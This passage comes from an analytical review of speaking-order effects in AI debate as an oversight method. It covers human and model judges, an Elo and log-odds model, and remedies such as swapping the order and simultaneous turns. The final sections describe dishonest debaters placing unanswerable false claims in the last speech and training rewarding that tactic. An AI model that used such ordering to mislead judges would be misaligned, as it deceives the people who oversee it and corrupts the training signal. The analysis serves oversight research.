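The stories gave participants different kinds of evidence. In the necklace story, the thief's pointed heels left marks in the carpet. Of the 34 participants who based their choice on physical evidence in that story, 29 (85%) were right, compared with 4 of the other 16 (25%). The briefcase story offered mostly impressions of four train porters, such as how friendly or clumsy they seemed. Across the briefcase and trophy stories, participants relied on physical evidence only three times. A strong clue like the heel marks could explain why the culprit's side did well in the necklace debate, regardless of when it spoke.

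Two other comparisons make story difficulty a less convincing explanation. One uses votes from readers of the website that published the mysteries. The other uses the six AI models that screened the debates for Liu and colleagues and received the same texts as the participants.

| Story | Culprit's side spoke | Website readers who blamed the culprit | Models that chose the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
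| Missing quarterback | first | 84% | 3 of 6 |
| Diamond necklace | first | 53% | 2 of 6 |
| Missing briefcase | second | 58% | 3 of 6 |
| Stolen trophy | second | 86% | 5 of 6 |

The reader percentages are calculated from "guilty" votes for the two suspects in each debate. By this measure, the culprits who came second in the debates were slightly easier to identify (72% on average) than those who came first (68%). Participants in the experiment did much worse than website readers on the two stories where the culprit came second, but about equally well on the other two. We would expect this if speaking second hurt the culprit's side. However, the website readers had the complete stories, and a debater may have made a poor case from good evidence.

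The models' verdicts in the debates without tricks, shown in the table, also favored the second speaker. The models chose the culprit in 5 of 12 verdicts when the culprit's side spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second, so they chose the first speaker in only 9 of 24. Across all 68 debates, they chose the first speaker about 40% of the time. If the arguments for the culprit had been clearly better in the quarterback and necklace debates, we might expect the models' verdicts to reflect that. But the models may themselves have favored the second speaker regardless of the arguments, and what persuades a model may not persuade a person.

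A real first-speaker advantage seems somewhat more likely than not in these debates, but its size is very uncertain. If half the participants had judged each story in the opposite order, the same number of participants could have given a much more precise estimate, with a margin of error of about ±10 points for those four stories. More stories would still be needed to show whether the effect is general.

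If the advantage is real, the format may help explain why it differs from the usual result in mock trials. Participants knew nothing about the case beforehand, so the first speaker could choose which facts they learned first. Participants could also reread earlier turns, which should reduce any advantage from being fresh in memory. The second side gained little from speaking last, because the researchers had each debater rebut a fixed outline of the opponent's accusation, so the last speaker could not answer the other side's rebuttal.

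### How other human studies handle order

Researchers who run AI debates usually try to remove order effects rather than measure them. One method is simultaneous turns, in which both debaters write before seeing each other's text for that round, so neither gets the last reply. The judge still reads one text before the other, so researchers also swap their order.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* combines both methods. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 scientific and technological questions, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Including the swapped versions, there were 200 debates. People who judged alone and answered the debated question were 41.3% accurate before the debate and 57.6% accurate after it.

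This average pools both orders, so an order effect could be present without changing it. If the correct side won 68% of the time when it came first and 48% when it came second, average accuracy would still be 58%, despite an order difference of −20 points. The percentages imply that 92 people were in this condition. With about 46 people per order, a comparison of the two orders could reliably detect only an effect of about 29 points or more.

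The researchers credit the practice of swapping arguments to two earlier projects that also used human judges, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* by Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They also gave each participant only one debate, unlike Salman Rahman and colleagues in a 2025 study of controversial claims. When people judge several debates, the first can influence how they judge the next, which is a separate problem from speaker order within a debate.

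Readers can learn the size of the order effect only if researchers both swap the order and publish the results for each order, as Liu and colleagues did.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that sequential turns can bias the judge towards the second speaker, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments* avoids them for that reason. The 2025 paper also compares debaters' Elo scores, which rate competitors from their wins and losses, under simultaneous and sequential turns. GPT-4o did much better with simultaneous turns, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better with sequential ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well with both. The format may therefore suit some debaters better than others, although the overall ranking of models stayed similar.

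### When the judge is a model

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared simultaneous and sequential turns using model judges. The researchers thought sequential turns might favor the second debater, which could rebut the first debater's final argument without facing a reply. They found no significant difference between the formats and concluded that this asymmetry was unimportant.

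That conclusion may be too strong, because average accuracy can be the same in both formats even if the order changes many individual verdicts.

The same researchers did find that model judges often preferred one position, and more so in debates than in other procedures. When the judge considered each debate in both orders, average accuracy did not change significantly and its variance fell slightly. We would expect this if the position effects mostly cancelled out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* also found a position preference in its model judges.

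*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) separated two influences on an AI judge's verdict, which side spoke last and which answer came first in the judge's instructions. The wording of the answer labels also affected the verdict. With all three influences removed, GPT-3.5 still leaned towards the side supporting the motion and GPT-4 towards the side opposing it.

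They also found that a remedy could appear to reduce an order effect by adding a second bias. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the answer in second place, which was always the opposing side. Asking it to write an analysis before deciding seemed to reduce this preference, but in a pilot test the analysis appeared to add a new bias towards the supporting side, which partly offset the old one. If the supporting side had been in second place, the two biases would have reinforced each other.

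These models are now old. In a more recent and much larger study, *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve model judges on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. The judges compared the responses on five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness, and could declare a tie. The researchers then swapped the two responses and asked again.

On average, the judges chose whichever response came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. They gave the same verdict after the swap in 64.8%. The table shows how much this varied. The order difference is calculated from the published position scores, counting a tie as half a vote for each response.

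| Judge | First place won both times | Second place won both times | Verdict unchanged | Order difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% | −48 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.5% | 1.5% | 70.9% | −19 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% | +1 point |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% | 0 points |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% | +7 points |
| Average of all twelve | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% | −14 points |

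Individual judges varied widely around the average of −14 points. The smallest models very strongly favoured the first case, while the best judges had little preference and GPT-5 slightly favoured the second. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest current models may behave differently.

A judge can also be unreliable without favouring either position on average. Qwen3-32B chose the two positions almost equally often, yet it changed nearly a third of its verdicts after the swap. Some of these changes are probably random, because Mikhailov and colleagues ran each judge only once per order. Repeating the same comparison without changing the order would show how many.

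The preference also depended on the task. It was strongest when judges compared relevance (−20 points) and weakest when they compared naturalness (−6 points). This variation is one reason not to apply the figures directly to AI debate. Another is that the responses in these pairs were separate answers to a user's request, and neither criticised the other.

### A swap test in debates about news

In *Debate-to-Detect*, Han, Zheng and Tang (2025) tested speaking order in debates where copies of GPT-4o argue over whether a news item is real or fake. A model then summarises the debate, and five more score it on criteria such as factuality and clarity. Each of the five divides seven points between the sides, and the side with more of the 35 points wins.

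In Han and colleagues' debates, the side arguing that the item was real normally spoke first. They reversed the order for 100 fake and 100 real items, and the verdict changed for 7 of the fake items and 5 of the real ones. The order difference in this sample was therefore at most 6 percentage points, which would require all 12 changes to have favoured the same speaking position.

Random variation may explain most of the changes. In a second test, Han and colleagues kept the speaking order and only renamed the sides "Supporter" and "Skeptic". This changed 9 verdicts, nearly as many as reversing the order did. The debaters' wording varied between runs, so rerunning the original debates might also have changed a few verdicts.

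In all 12 verdicts that changed after the order swap, the scores moved by five points or less, which suggests that these debates were already close. The summary may also have kept the other verdicts from changing by reorganising the arguments before the judges scored them. The test supports Han and colleagues' claim that their system is fairly robust to order, but it does not show that GPT-4o would be equally robust without the summary and the panel.

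### Debates without a separate judge

"Debate" also describes a procedure in which several AI agents discuss a question and may change their answers as they go. The agents have no assigned sides, and there is often no outside judge, so an order effect in this setting measures how much the agents influence one another.

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, studied groups of one stronger agent and two weaker ones. The agents answered multiple-choice questions over four rounds, always speaking in the same order, and a majority vote decided the final answer. The researchers tested ten combinations of models on four sets of questions.

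When the two sides started with different answers and the group adopted one of them, it chose the stronger agent's answer 79.8% of the time if that agent spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. This is an order difference of −21 points, almost the same as Liu and colleagues' overall figure. The group was also slightly more accurate when the stronger agent went first (68.8% against 66.4%). Going last reduced the stronger agent's influence less when it was much more capable than the others.

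The two experiments produced similar figures but may have measured different effects. In Xu and colleagues' groups, an agent that speaks later has read the earlier answers and can adopt one of them, which a debater with an assigned side cannot do. Deference seems to explain part of the effect, because telling the stronger agent to be less agreeable raised its influence by 9.6 points when it spoke last.

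Xu and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues that found the opposite effect. Later opinions had more influence when the agents' opinions were written independently and only their positions in the text varied. Early speakers may therefore gain influence mainly by shaping what the others write next, which they can't do when every text is fixed in advance.

Early influence can also fade during a long discussion. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American agent discuss political questions in all six possible speaking orders. A separate model rated each agent's attitude from 1 to 7 in every round.

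Speaking order had a significant effect on average attitudes in the debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three agents tended to lean further right at the start if the Republican spoke first, and further left if the Democrat did. After ten rounds, their final attitudes were generally similar whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first. A verdict taken after the opening statements could therefore have shown a primacy effect that was mostly gone by the end.

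## Could an effect of this size decide debates between closely matched AI debaters?

Presentation order could decide a debate if judges would otherwise be almost evenly divided, but not if one debater had a large lead. An effect as large as the one in the theft case could lose the better debater the majority if that debater would win less than about 63% of judges in a neutral order. An order difference of 5 percentage points could do so only if the debater would win less than 52.5%.

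### A model of quality and position

Suppose many judges read the same debate. A simple model of how they vote has two terms on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of winning in the favoured position = q + b

log-odds of winning in the other position = q − b

Here q is a debater's quality advantage, the log-odds of winning if position had no effect. The position advantage b is half the difference in log-odds between the two orders. The better debater has a positive q and would win most judges in a neutral order, but loses the majority in the unfavoured position if b is larger than q.

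"Quality" covers everything other than position that persuades judges, so a debater can have a positive q and still be wrong. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that AI systems may argue some views more effectively than others, whether or not they are true.

In the theft case, the two orders differed by about 1.1 in log-odds, so b is half that, or 0.55. That is enough to bring any neutral win rate up to 63% down to 50% or below. In the detective debates, the odds ratio of 0.42 gives a b of about 0.43, which is enough to do the same to neutral win rates up to 61%. The calculation is the same in both directions, although the theft case favoured the side that came last and the detective debates favoured the side that came first.

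In an evenly balanced contest, the limit is 50% plus half the order difference. The theft case's margin of error for that difference is 13 to 39 points, which puts the limit between about 57% and 70%. The limit for the detective debates is much less certain because each story used a fixed order, so the true position effect could be zero.

Researchers often rate debaters on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A lead of D points means the stronger player's odds of winning are 10 to the power of D/400, so a 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning. Multiplying log-odds by about 174 converts them to Elo points, so the favoured position is worth about 95 points in the theft case and 75 in the detective debates. Moving a debater from the worse position to the better one is worth twice as much.

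The last two columns of the table show a debater's win rate in the favoured position and then in the other.

| Order effect | b | Elo points | Overturns neutral win rates up to | Debater at 55% in a neutral order | Debater at 90% in a neutral order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft case | 0.55 | 95 | 63% | 68%, 41% | 94%, 84% |
| Detective debates | 0.43 | 75 | 61% | 65%, 44% | 93%, 85% |
| 5-point order difference | 0.10 | 17 | 52.5% | 57%, 53% | 91%, 89% |
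| No order effect | 0 | 0 | none | 55%, 55% | 90%, 90% |

The debater at 90% keeps a large majority in every row. An order effect as large as the one in the theft case would still change about one verdict in ten, which matters if a single judge decides.

### How close are AI debates?

AI debate is designed for evenly matched opponents. The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* were two copies of one model, with no Elo gap between them.

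Debates may stay close even as models improve. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, the debaters' performance stayed constant as general ability increased, while the judge's performance improved. This makes sense if both debaters improve together, because each then faces a stronger opponent.

However, debates between equally skilled debaters can be very one-sided, because one debater may have a much easier side to argue. Suppose two debaters are equal overall, but q varies between questions along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A debater's neutral win rate would be between 12% and 88% in about two-thirds of debates. An effect as large as the theft case's would decide which side the majority favored in about 22% of debates, the detective-debate effect in about 17%, and a 5-point effect in about 4%. The spread of 2 is invented, but any realistic spread leads to the same conclusion,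 that order decides only a minority of debates, and that these are the ones where judges most need help.

For the same reason, a win rate pooled over many questions understates the effect of position on close debates. In this example, 63% of judges choose the debater in the favoured position when q is zero, but only about 58% do across all questions.

For AI safety, the most important gap is between the correct side and the incorrect one, and this gap was small in two studies with human judges. In the detective debates, the log-odds midpoint of the correct side's two win rates (63% and 41%) is about 52%, so q is about 0.08, or 15 Elo points. If the position effect is real, being right helped about a fifth as much as speaking first. In the same study, Liu and colleagues found that rhetorical tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, or about 60 Elo points, towards the side that used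 them.

The correct side did better in *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, where people who judged alone were 57.6% accurate after the debate. That corresponds to a lead of about 53 Elo points, still less than the 75-point position effect. If that effect applied there, the correct side would win about 68% of judges in the favoured position and 47% in the other. Both figures are averages over many debates, so they do not show that each debate was close.

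Elo ratings can also measure how closely matched two models are, but they need a lot of data. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate one another on 145 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas. If each question gave one independent verdict per pair of models, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% would be about ±8 percentage points, or ±57 Elo points. Repeated verdicts on the same question would narrow it somewhat. If one speaking position gave a 75-point Elo advantage, a model that always spoke in that position could therefore seem clearly better than an equal opponent. Carro and colleagues avoided this by alternating which model opened the sequential debates.

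### Close choices outside debate

In *Leader-Driven Primacy* (Carlson, Meloy and Russo, 2006), consumers learned about the attributes of two equally attractive brands and then chose one. Putting information that favoured one brand first made people more likely to choose that brand. The effect also appeared when that brand was inferior, and when people did not have to say which brand they currently preferred.

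The same researchers then tested whether order could make people choose against their own stated preferences in *Choosing an Inferior Alternative* (Russo, Carlson and Meloy, 2006). They constructed pairs of restaurants in which one was worse by each person's own judgments. Two weeks later, people chose between the restaurants, now renamed, after seeing their attributes one at a time. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's summary of the paper, 41% chose the worse restaurant in a control choice, compared with 62% when the order of attributes favoured it. They were just as confident in their choices, and those who thought they had been biased had not distorted the information more than others.

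In the model, a rise from 41% to 62% is a shift of 0.85 in log-odds, or nearly 150 Elo points. The whole shift counts as b because the comparison is with a neutral order rather than the opposite one. It is larger than any effect in the table above.

According to Marginal Revolution's post on *Choosing an Inferior Alternative* (2007), the researchers began with the worse restaurant's best attribute, ended with its second-best and put its weakest attributes in the middle, rather than just putting one side first. The restaurant could therefore benefit from both primacy and recency. A debater can arrange its own arguments this way but can't move its opponent's best ones to the middle. In the control condition, 41% of people went against their earlier judgment even without a targeted order, which suggests that preferences were also unstable.

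These results are fairly typical of research on close choices. In *Predecisional Information Distortion*, DeKay (2015) reports that changing the order of information usually changes the share choosing an option by 20 to 30 percentage points or more. If opinion is evenly divided, this is a b of about 0.4 to 0.6, close to the values for the theft case and the detective debates. DeKay attributes the effect to people interpreting later information as favouring the option they already prefer, even when they can earn money for accuracy. Two studies of doctors, however, found either a recency effect or no order effect, possibly because the later evidence came with more questions and so received more attention.

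In all these experiments, each new item compared both options. When Carlson and colleagues instead put everything about one brand on one page and everything about the other on a second, the early favourite's advantage disappeared. A debate in which the speakers take turns is somewhere between these formats. The consumer studies are therefore good evidence that order can overturn a close choice, but weak evidence that the first speaker will win a debate.

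*How persuasive messages can influence behavior without awareness* (Russo and Chaxel, 2010) is a closer comparison because it tests a persuasive opening. Students saw award-winning commercials for two beach resorts, one better suited to the audience, and read five neutral texts about the resorts. The better-suited resort got 68% of choices when the commercials came before the texts, 52% when they came after, and 49% with no commercials. With 44 people in each order, the 16-point gap has a margin of error of about ±20 points, so it is only suggestive. Students in both orders gave the commercials about 19 of 100 importance points, so those who saw them first did not seem to notice any extra influence.

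Researchers can't yet predict the direction of the effect from theory. Mischkowski, Glöckner and Lewisch (2021) point out in *Information search, coherence effects, and their interplay in legal decision making* that theories in which people build one consistent account predict primacy, while judgments in the theft case showed recency. A developer therefore can't correct verdicts by giving the first or last speaker a standard handicap, and has to either measure the effect for the judges and debate format in use or balance the speaking order.

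### Why more judges do not remove the bias

Adding judges reduces the influence of luck, but it does not help if position pushes every judge in the same direction. Suppose two debaters are equally good, and all the judges read the debate in the same order and vote independently. Position raises one debater's chance of winning each judge's vote from 50% to 55%. In the other position, that debater's chance would be 45%, so the order difference is 10 points.

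| Number of judges | Chance that the favoured debater wins the majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

A larger panel can make the result worse if every judge hears the cases in the same order, because adding judges reduces random error but not the order effect. Suppose the debater in the unfavoured position is slightly better and would win 52% of judges in a neutral order. If the order effect lowers that share to 47%, the debater would win only about 27% of panels of 101 judges.

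Splitting the panel works much better. If 51 judges read the debate in one order and 50 in the other, two equally matched debaters each have about a 50% chance of winning a majority.

Panels of AI judges can have the same problem, since different models may be biased toward the same position. Mikhailov and colleagues scored single judges and majority votes from 0 to 100 on how well they recovered people's preferences. The best single judge scored 49.4, a vote of the top five 48.9 and a vote of all twelve 45.7. Shared errors could explain why voting did not help, but so could the weaker judges' votes.

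The human annotators in that project also chose the response labelled A in 58% to 64% of non-tied judgments on every criterion except safety. This may be a position effect, or those responses may have been better.

### What each way of balancing the order corrects

The simplest remedy is to choose the order at random. This balances the two positions over many debates, but the order still favours one side in each debate. With an effect as large as the theft case's, a debater that would win 55% of judges in a neutral order wins either 68% or 41%, depending on the coin toss. The average is 54.6%, close to the neutral rate, but the toss can still decide an important debate.

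Judging the same debate in both orders and averaging the results also corrects for order effects in each debate. A model can judge both orders without remembering its first verdict, but human judges would remember theirs, so each order needs a separate group of people.

But two verdicts are rarely enough to settle a close debate. In the example above, if a different person judges each order, the two disagree on the winner 53% of the time. Using more judges, or asking judges for probabilities, would give a clearer answer.

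A third remedy, simultaneous speeches, gives both sides the same opportunity to reply. Reading order still has an effect, but the texts can be swapped without breaking the exchange, so judgments from the two orders can be properly averaged.

Carro and colleagues combined these methods in their simultaneous debates. Each pair of models argued each question twice, switching sides the second time, and the judge read every debate in both orders, so 12 debates per question produced 24 verdicts. Switching sides corrects for one answer being easier to defend, while swapping the texts corrects for reading order. A study that does only one of these can still mistake an easier side or a favourable reading order for debating skill.

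If immediate replies help the judge, simultaneous speeches lose that help, but in some tasks the loss may be small. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a format in which one model proposes an answer to a coding or logic problem and another agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge's performance, and almost all the benefit came from the critic's first response.

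If rebuttals usually add so little, a large advantage for the last speaker is probably mostly bias. But a judge can check code and logic puzzles more directly than a moral argument or a detective story. In fields where judges depend on debaters to find flaws, a rebuttal may add much more.

### When averaging the two orders fails

Averaging across the two versions of a debate assumes that they differ only in order. In a sequential debate, the second speech answers the first, so moving it to the front makes the exchange incoherent. The experimenter has to run the debate again with the other side opening, and the debaters will then make different arguments.

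Suppose an honest debater wins 80% of judges when speaking second, because the reply exposes a false claim. When the honest debater speaks first, the opponent makes the false claim at the end and nobody answers it, so the honest debater wins only 50%. The 30-point gap is not pure bias, because judges who heard the reply had a relevant fact that the other judges lacked. The 80% is therefore probably the better guide to who was right. Averaging the two results to 65% gives the less informative debate equal weight.

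Averaging over both orders also fails if speaking last helps one debater more than the other. Suppose debaters A and B would be evenly matched if order had no effect. Speaking last gains A 0.9 in log-odds, perhaps because A is good at making bold claims that need an answer, but gains B only 0.1. A then wins 71% of judges when speaking last and 47.5% when B speaks last. The average is 59%, so A looks better than B even though they are equally good.

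Another pair of debaters would produce the same results if A had a quality advantage of 0.4 and speaking last were worth 0.5 to both. Win rates from the two orders give only two numbers, which are not enough to estimate a quality advantage and a separate position advantage for each debater. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could have the same debaters speak simultaneously, or could give the side that spoke first a final reply. If A's lead disappears, it probably came from having the last word.

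Speaking last may well help dishonest debaters more than honest ones. An honest debater loses little by speaking early, because a true claim can survive a reply, whereas a false claim is safest when no reply can follow. Balancing the speaking order would then still leave the dishonest side with an advantage, and the averaged results would not reveal it.

### Noise in verdicts and bias in training

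How much an order effect matters also depends on how the verdict is used. If people use a debate to answer one important question, the effect can cause a wrong answer. In training, a developer rewards debaters over thousands of debates, so individual mistakes matter less if they do not consistently favour the same behaviour.

If the order is random, position mainly adds a little noise to the training signal. Detecting the advantage of a debater who would win 55% of debates without an order effect takes about 16% more debates if the effect is as large as the theft case's, and about 10% more if it is as large as the detective-debate effect. The verdict in a close debate is already nearly random, so an order effect that occasionally changes it in either direction adds little uncertainty.

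A developer with a fixed budget for judges should therefore usually use it to have more debates judged, or split each panel between the two orders. A hundred judges who all read one debate in the same order produce a reliable label for that order, but if the debate is close, the label may mostly reflect which case came first.

A fixed order is much more harmful because more data does not shrink the error. If one of two equal debaters always has a position worth 75 Elo points, it will win about 61% of judgments, whether there are a hundred debates or a million. Training will treat this as a real difference in quality.

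In some formats, the developer can't randomise which model goes first, because a critic can't respond to an answer before another model has proposed it. Suppose a judge would accept 20% of wrong answers in a neutral order. If going first gave the proposer the same advantage as in the detective debates, the judge would accept about 28%.

That increase of 8 points would cancel most or all of the benefit that Elasky and colleagues found. In the three pairings of models where debate helped, adding a critic reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 points. Their judges were models, which may not share any human preference for the first speaker. But a developer who uses this format should check whether theirs do because, as Elasky and colleagues explain, accepting a bad answer in training teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good one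 only withholds a reward.

Random order also leaves debaters with an incentive to save false claims for the debates in which they speak last. Both sides speak last equally often, so win rates by side will look fair. But a debater that uses this tactic will win more often than one that does not, and training will reward it. To remove the incentive, the developer would have to give the other side a reply, bar new claims from the final speech, or use a judge that discounts claims nobody has had a chance to answer.
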